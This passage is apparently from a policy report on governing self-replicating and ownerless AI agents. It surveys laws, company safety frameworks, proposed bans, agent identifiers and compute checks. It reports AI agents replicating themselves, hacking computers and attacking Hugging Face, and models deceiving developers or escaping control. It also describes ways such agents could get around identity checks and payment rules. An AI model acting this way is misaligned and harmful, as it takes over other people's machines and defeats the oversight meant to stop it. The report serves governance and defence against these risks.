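The Act also sets rules for general-purpose models, on which most agents run. One of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the law, lists models making copies of themselves as a possible systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication as one possible source. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a policy document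 in METR's collection, uses the same definition.

Which models this covers depends mainly on how much computation was used to train them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would exceed that only after about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. If it used a similar amount for Qwen3.6-27B, which hacked its way through computers in four countries in Palisade's test, that model is below the threshold. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this is not automatic.

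Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act suits products with clear limits and fairly stable risks, and that agents have neither. They describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, where it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An inspector who had approved the improved version at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would behave at the Journal. An agent that has been rewriting its own instructions for a year is even harder to assess in advance.

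California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

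Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so a model that escaped and paid for its own servers might not qualify. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

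Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for AI agents recommends that organisations limit what their agents can access, make them traceable and keep people accountable for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, lists self-replication and the autonomous acquisition of resources among possible future risks. Neither framework is binding. However, China's Cybersecurity Law has required real-name registration for internet access and many online services since 2017, so an agent there would usually need somebody's identity to open an account.

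An agent that no company runs can fall outside all of these rules. Hu and Rong point out that even the EU's exemptions for open-source AI rest on the assumption that a provider can be found, and don't mention pseudonymous developers or agents that support themselves.

### What AI companies have promised

Some press reports claim that AI companies weakened their own safety policies just as their models learned to replicate, but the policies themselves support only part of this claim. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* makes the strongest version of it. The article compares Palisade's results for Claude with policy changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, and concludes that safeguards were weakened in near-perfect step with rising capability.

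Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, listed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" among the triggers for stronger safeguards (quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). The second version replaced this with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic treated the checkpoint as an early warning for automated AI research and other capabilities. The second version also narrowed the policy's focus from containment, which included stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere, to security against theft.

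According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the second version took effect on 15 October 2024, seven months before the release of Claude Opus 4, which succeeded in 6% of Palisade's runs. Anthropic did remove self-replication as a trigger, but it made the main change before the rise that Live in the Future describes.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has no such trigger either. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last is the closest to replication, and covers systems with wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for deception, which could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. That might cover a Claude model trying to escape from Anthropic's own computers,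 but it would not obviously cover a customer using Claude to install Qwen on strangers' servers, which is what Palisade tested.

For these thresholds, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a real problem, but Anthropic's approach makes the strictest part of the policy only a recommendation.

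OpenAI's record is more mixed. The trial version of its Preparedness Framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that, after safeguards, still scored above "medium" in any tracked category, including model autonomy, which covered replication. In April 2025 the company made "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a research category, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines research categories as capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

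Readers disagreed about whether this was progress. Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised the new framework for emphasizing threats such as autonomous replication more strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially with replication. Both readings are reasonable, because OpenAI named the danger more clearly than before but a dangerous result no longer blocked a release.

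Since then, the danger has partly returned as a factor in decisions to release models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU code. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, and the top tier's examples include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and the top one is for models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, although a much weaker model can already copy itself onto a badly protected server. OpenAI's list of possible causes of loss of control also leaves out self-replication, which the EU code includes.

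Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. That description nearly defines a utility-like agent that replicates. The September 2025 version has no such threshold and deals instead with models whose reasoning could help them undermine human control.

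Events may influence these policies more than published thresholds do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Companies can also loosen their promises as easily as they tighten them, and Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between April and July 2026. None of these policies binds people who download an open model and build an agent from it.

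### Banning fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think developers should not build such agents at all. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. Its four authors all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026.

One way to rank AI systems is by how much the model controls. In the simplest systems, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. In others, the model chooses between fixed paths, picks which tools to use, or decides whether to carry on. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond limits that people set in advance.

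Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents become more dangerous as people give up more control to them. A language model's errors do little harm if a person reads the answer and ignores it. When the model chooses which tools to use, a mistake leads to the wrong action, and over many steps one error can cause others. Outsiders can also hijack an agent, steal private information through it and use that information to find more victims. A system that can run any code it writes could override the controls meant to limit the damage.

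They accept that autonomous agents can do useful work, but they see no further benefit in autonomy itself. They doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense, with beliefs and reasons of their own, so they see no benefit of that kind to weigh against the risks. They recommend semi-autonomous agents, which could do much of the same work while people keep some control.

Their definition doesn't match the danger very well. It could cover ordinary programming assistants, which write and run code every day, often under close supervision. Those assistants arguably fall outside it because they work within limits set in advance, but then the classification depends on what those limits are. An agent that never writes any code could still be dangerous if its fixed tools let it rent servers, copy files and send money. Such an agent could pay its own bills for years without being fully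 autonomous by this definition.

A ban on release would fit the problem better. It could forbid deploying an agent that can copy or fund itself and that no identifiable person can stop. Boudry's proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents is close to this. Researchers could still run experiments like Palisade's on their own machines, and programming assistants would remain legal.

Neither kind of ban would stop everyone, least of all the people Dean Ball has met who intend to release self-sovereign agents. But a law can be worth having even if some people break it. In the earlier example, where people release one agent a month and each lasts two months, at least one agent is running 86% of the time. That figure would fall to 63% if a ban stopped half the releases, and to about 15% if defenders also cut each agent's life to ten days.

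A ban would also help companies that now have to judge each case. A cloud company could close an ownerless agent's account because the agent was illegal, without having to show that it had hurt anyone. But a ban on release would not prevent accidents. Nobody released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. Only limits on what companies build and how they test it could have prevented that attack, which is an advantage of Mitchell and colleagues' broader position.

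### Letting lawful agents work

Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, thinks a full ban would make things worse, because crime would become the main way for an ownerless agent to pay for its compute if the law shut it out of honest work. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened the problems it was supposed to solve. He would instead let law-abiding agents trade, and would blacklist criminal ones and freeze their assets, so that agents benefit from behaving well.

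The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. Drug bans work poorly because many users want drugs whatever the law is and have no legal substitute. Someone who wants a cheap translation can get one from a company's agent, so banning ownerless agents would leave few customers unserved. Legalizing trade with ownerless agents could also increase their number, because more people would release them if they could earn money openly.

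Ball can reply that these agents are coming anyway, and that the law should be ready for them. Readers of his essay disputed that the agents are inevitable, and one called it outrageous that people working in AI keep saying so. But his argument doesn't depend on every such agent being inevitable. Once an agent is running and nobody can easily stop it, taking away its honest income gives it a reason to steal. A country could therefore forbid new releases but treat existing agents more gently if they register and obey the law. But under this compromise, people might release agents illegally in the hope of registering them later.

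Ball would still keep ownerless agents out of some activities. He thinks they should not be able to buy land by default, and he wants it to be hard for them to affect the physical world. Anyone can connect a bulldozer to the internet, and a capable agent could then drive it. Ball suggests that the bulldozer should work only for agents connected to a responsible human. This rule would be easier to enforce than most, because there are fewer bulldozers than web accounts and the manufacturer could build the check into each one. But an agent might get around the check by hacking the bulldozer's controls.

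### How an agent identifier would work

All this requires a way to tell agents apart. Ball compares the identifier he wants to a US Social Security number, which stays with a person for life. Nobody has built the whole system, but the necessary cryptography exists. It could work like this:

1. A person proves her identity to a registrar, which might be a company, a charity or a public body. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key. The registrar issues a certificate that links the public key to a number, and keeps a confidential record of who is responsible.
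2. When the agent wants to open an account or buy something, the seller sends it a random number to sign. The agent signs with its private key and shows its certificate.
3. The seller checks the signature and asks the registrar whether the certificate is still valid. It then records the agent's number with the transaction.
4. If the agent commits fraud, the victim reports the number. A court can order the registrar to reveal the responsible person, and the registrar can cancel the certificate so that other sellers refuse the agent.

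An ownerless agent would go through the same steps, but its record would show that no person was responsible. Sellers could then decide whether to deal with it, and might require it to post a bond first.

The identifier shows only that whoever is using it holds the private key. If the agent copies its key along with its other files, forty copies can use the same identifier. Sealed hardware could prevent this by keeping the key inside one processor. A thief who takes over somebody's assistant could also act under its owner's identifier, and the owner would have to explain what happened.

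Cancelling a certificate achieves little if the agent can immediately get another. Suppose an agent has $32 left each week after paying its bills. If it loses its registration deposit for fraud and must pay another $500 to register again, it will need more than 15 weeks of savings to replace its identity. But the same deposit would also discourage a student with an honest hobby project.

Ball considers attaching identifiers to whole families of models instead. If one agent running on a certain model committed crimes, sellers might blacklist every ownerless agent that used it. He suggests this could give AI systems that help develop their successors a reason to make those successors behave well, though he says the threshold for blacklisting should be much higher than one crime. The scheme would work badly for open models, because anyone could shut down rival agents by committing crimes with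 a copy of their model, or retrain the weights until they no longer clearly belonged to the family.

A virus-like agent can ignore the identifier system because it enters badly protected computers through security flaws, which it can exploit without identifying itself. Identifiers would matter only when such an agent needed something from a business that checked them, such as an account with a model company.

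Registration could still help investigators find malicious agents by narrowing the search. Suppose a million agents visit a service and 100 of them are malicious, or one in 10,000. If 99% of the harmless agents register and none of the malicious ones do, about 10,100 unregistered agents remain, and about one in 100 of those is malicious. A malicious agent could respond by posing as a person, which is why Ball thinks human users would need identifiers too.

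### Checking who buys compute

Customer checks on compute would resemble those at banks. Before renting out a large amount of computing, a cloud company would ask for the customer's identity documents, find out who ultimately owned any company involved, and compare the names with sanctions lists. It would keep the records and check again if the customer's usage changed sharply. It would also have to look for customers who split one large order among several accounts. If a customer gave false answers, it would refuse the order or close the account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers in roughly this way.

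Ball agrees that nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing anonymously. But running an agent takes far less computing than training a leading model. An agent might spend $168 a week on compute, or about $730 a month. If checks began at $10,000 a month, thirteen such agents could share one account without triggering them. A threshold low enough to catch a single agent would also cover students, small companies and hobbyists.

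Lower limits might still help, because models struggled with identity checks in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. Newer models may do better. An agent with money can also pay a person to pass the check, though investigators could then question that person.

A virus-like agent can avoid customer identity checks because it hijacks its hosts instead of paying for them. On a hijacked cloud machine, the verified customer is the victim, but the check still helps a little because the cloud company knows whom to warn. It helps much less with a hijacked home computer, and not at all on a network of private owners who rent out processors without asking for names.

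### Constraints in the infrastructure

Hu and Rong think such identity rules fail in the hardest cases because they rely on someone to obey them. They argue that governing by instructions works only if the authorities can identify someone responsible, detect whether that person complies, and exercise power over them, and if the person's response changes what the system does. An anonymous agent leaves no one to identify, sealed hardware makes compliance harder to detect, and a network in many countries weakens the authorities' power over whoever is responsible. Tornado Cash failed the last condition, because its founder's imprisonment didn't alter the program.

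Supporters of technical constraints would build limits into the systems agents use. For example, a payment network could be built so that it can't process payments from unregistered agents. This limit would work without anyone having to find an agent's owner or threaten a fine.

Two draft standards for Ethereum suggest how this might work. One of them, ERC-8004, sets up public registers of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work, without requiring human owners to identify themselves. An agent that doesn't register can't build a reputation there, and other participants can't find it.

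ERC-8183 governs payment for a job. The customer puts money into a smart contract, which pays the agent only after an evaluator has confirmed its work. The parties can add conditions, such as a minimum reputation, that must be met before the money enters the contract. Hu and Rong present both standards as early experiments, and neither is in wide use.

Both standards have gaps. They affect only agents that choose to use them, and an agent could move to another blockchain with looser rules, as Hu and Rong acknowledge. An evaluator who confirms that an agent has written a hundred convincing emails may not care that they are for a fraud. Withholding payment also doesn't stop an agent that has savings or steals its compute.

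Hu and Rong answer that the authorities can't find every anonymous agent, but they can find the far smaller number of companies that make sealed processors and people who maintain a major blockchain. This is a good reply where supply is concentrated, as it is for sealed processors. If a manufacturer stopped vouching for its processors in certain uses, an ownerless agent would be much harder to trust, though it could still run.

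It also gives those companies a great deal of power. When a city requires fire exits, elected politicians have authorised the rule. Nobody elected the programmers who maintain a blockchain. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions for such constraints:

- Legitimacy requires that those who choose the constraints have a recognised right to do so. Votes by token holders are a poor substitute for elections, since few people take part and the rich have more votes.
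- Contestability requires a way to challenge and change a constraint, such as an upgrade procedure or an expiry date.
- Transparency requires explanations that ordinary people can understand, since publishing the code is not enough.
- Non-domination requires that no developer, investor or machine operator can use the system to exercise arbitrary power over others.

The conditions can conflict with the purpose of the constraints. Making a rule impossible to change protects it from agents that want to weaken it, but also preserves any mistake its designers made. Letting token holders change the rule makes it easier to correct, but an agent with enough money could buy tokens and vote. Limiting the vote to verified humans would prevent this, but would bring back the identity checks that the system was supposed to avoid.

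### Privacy, anonymous speech and open models

An identifier that made agents easy to trace would make their owners easy to trace too. If a woman's assistant books her medical appointments, orders her books and donates to a political party for her under one number, anyone who combines the records can learn a lot about her. A registration system could give the assistant a different number for each service and let only the registrar connect them. That would keep shops and websites from linking her records by number, but it would make the registrar's records attractive to hackers and governments.

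Ball wants people to keep the right to speak anonymously, and thinks a society without it lacks real freedom of expression. He suggests that a website could verify that a real person runs an account without finding out who that person is. This is technically possible, but people could sell or lend their proof of being human to an agent. Limiting each person to one proof per website would make this harder on a large scale. The system would also have to work for people who have no official documents, or who have good reason to hide from the government that issues them. Ball doubts that Americans would trust a federal identity scheme, and thinks a new company or charity may have to build the system instead.

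Even a perfect identifier would settle only part of the question. A reader of Ball's essay pointed out that knowing who is accountable for a decision doesn't show that the decision was right.

Hu and Rong cite work by Casper and others, who identified 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of models whose weights are public. A government might therefore want to stop developers from publishing models that replicate well. But this would make replication harder to study, because much of the evidence comes from open models that researchers at Fudan, Palisade and Toronto could run and examine freely. Open models also let people keep their data on their own computers and avoid depending on a few companies.

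Ball thinks restrictions would fail and that more open models might help people defend themselves. This is plausible for defence, since a small company could use a good open model to find flaws in its own servers. But attackers can use the same model, and many owners will never use it to protect their machines. Conficker survived for years on machines even though a free fix was available. A narrower rule would require developers to test whether a model can replicate itself before they publish its weights. Testing would cost little compared with training, and the rule would still allow most open releases, but models that are already public couldn't be recalled.

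### Which measures affect which agents

Identifiers, customer checks, asset freezes and payment rules all work by withholding something an agent tries to obtain openly, so they affect utility-like agents most. A virus-like agent that carries its own model and steals its compute needs very little from anyone who would check it.

Ordinary computer security does more against that kind of agent. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of most internet-connected consumer devices with easily guessed default passwords. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws in connected products, with most of its duties starting in December 2027. Neither law is about AI agents, but both could reduce the number of machines an agent can take over. They will do less to protect the old and unbranded devices already in people's homes.

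| Measure | Virus-like agent with its own model | Agent that copies its files and calls a company's model | Utility-like agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing agents that nobody can stop | Deters some builders; does nothing to copies already running | Deters some builders; gives the model company a reason to close accounts | Deters most open businesses; may push existing agents towards crime |
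| Safety rules for developers of large models | Little effect if it uses a small open model | Strong effect, because the developer can test the model and monitor requests | Strong effect only if it uses a company's model |
| Agent identifiers | Almost no effect | Strong effect if model companies require them | Strong effect if hosts and customers require them |
| Customer checks on compute | No effect on hijacked machines | Affect any servers it rents, if the limit is low enough | Affect ordinary cloud accounts, but not networks that skip the checks |
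| Asset freezes | No effect if it steals all it uses | Can stop it paying for its model | Strong effect on bank accounts and some stablecoins |
| Limits on buying land and operating machinery | Work only if it can't hack the machinery | Work only if it can't hack the machinery | Strong effect on agents that buy and operate things openly |
| Rules built into payment networks | No effect unless it uses the network | Affect only what it earns or spends there | Strong effect if it has no other way to get paid |
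| Security rules for connected devices | Leave it fewer machines to take over | Leave it fewer free machines for its files | Little effect unless it starts stealing compute |
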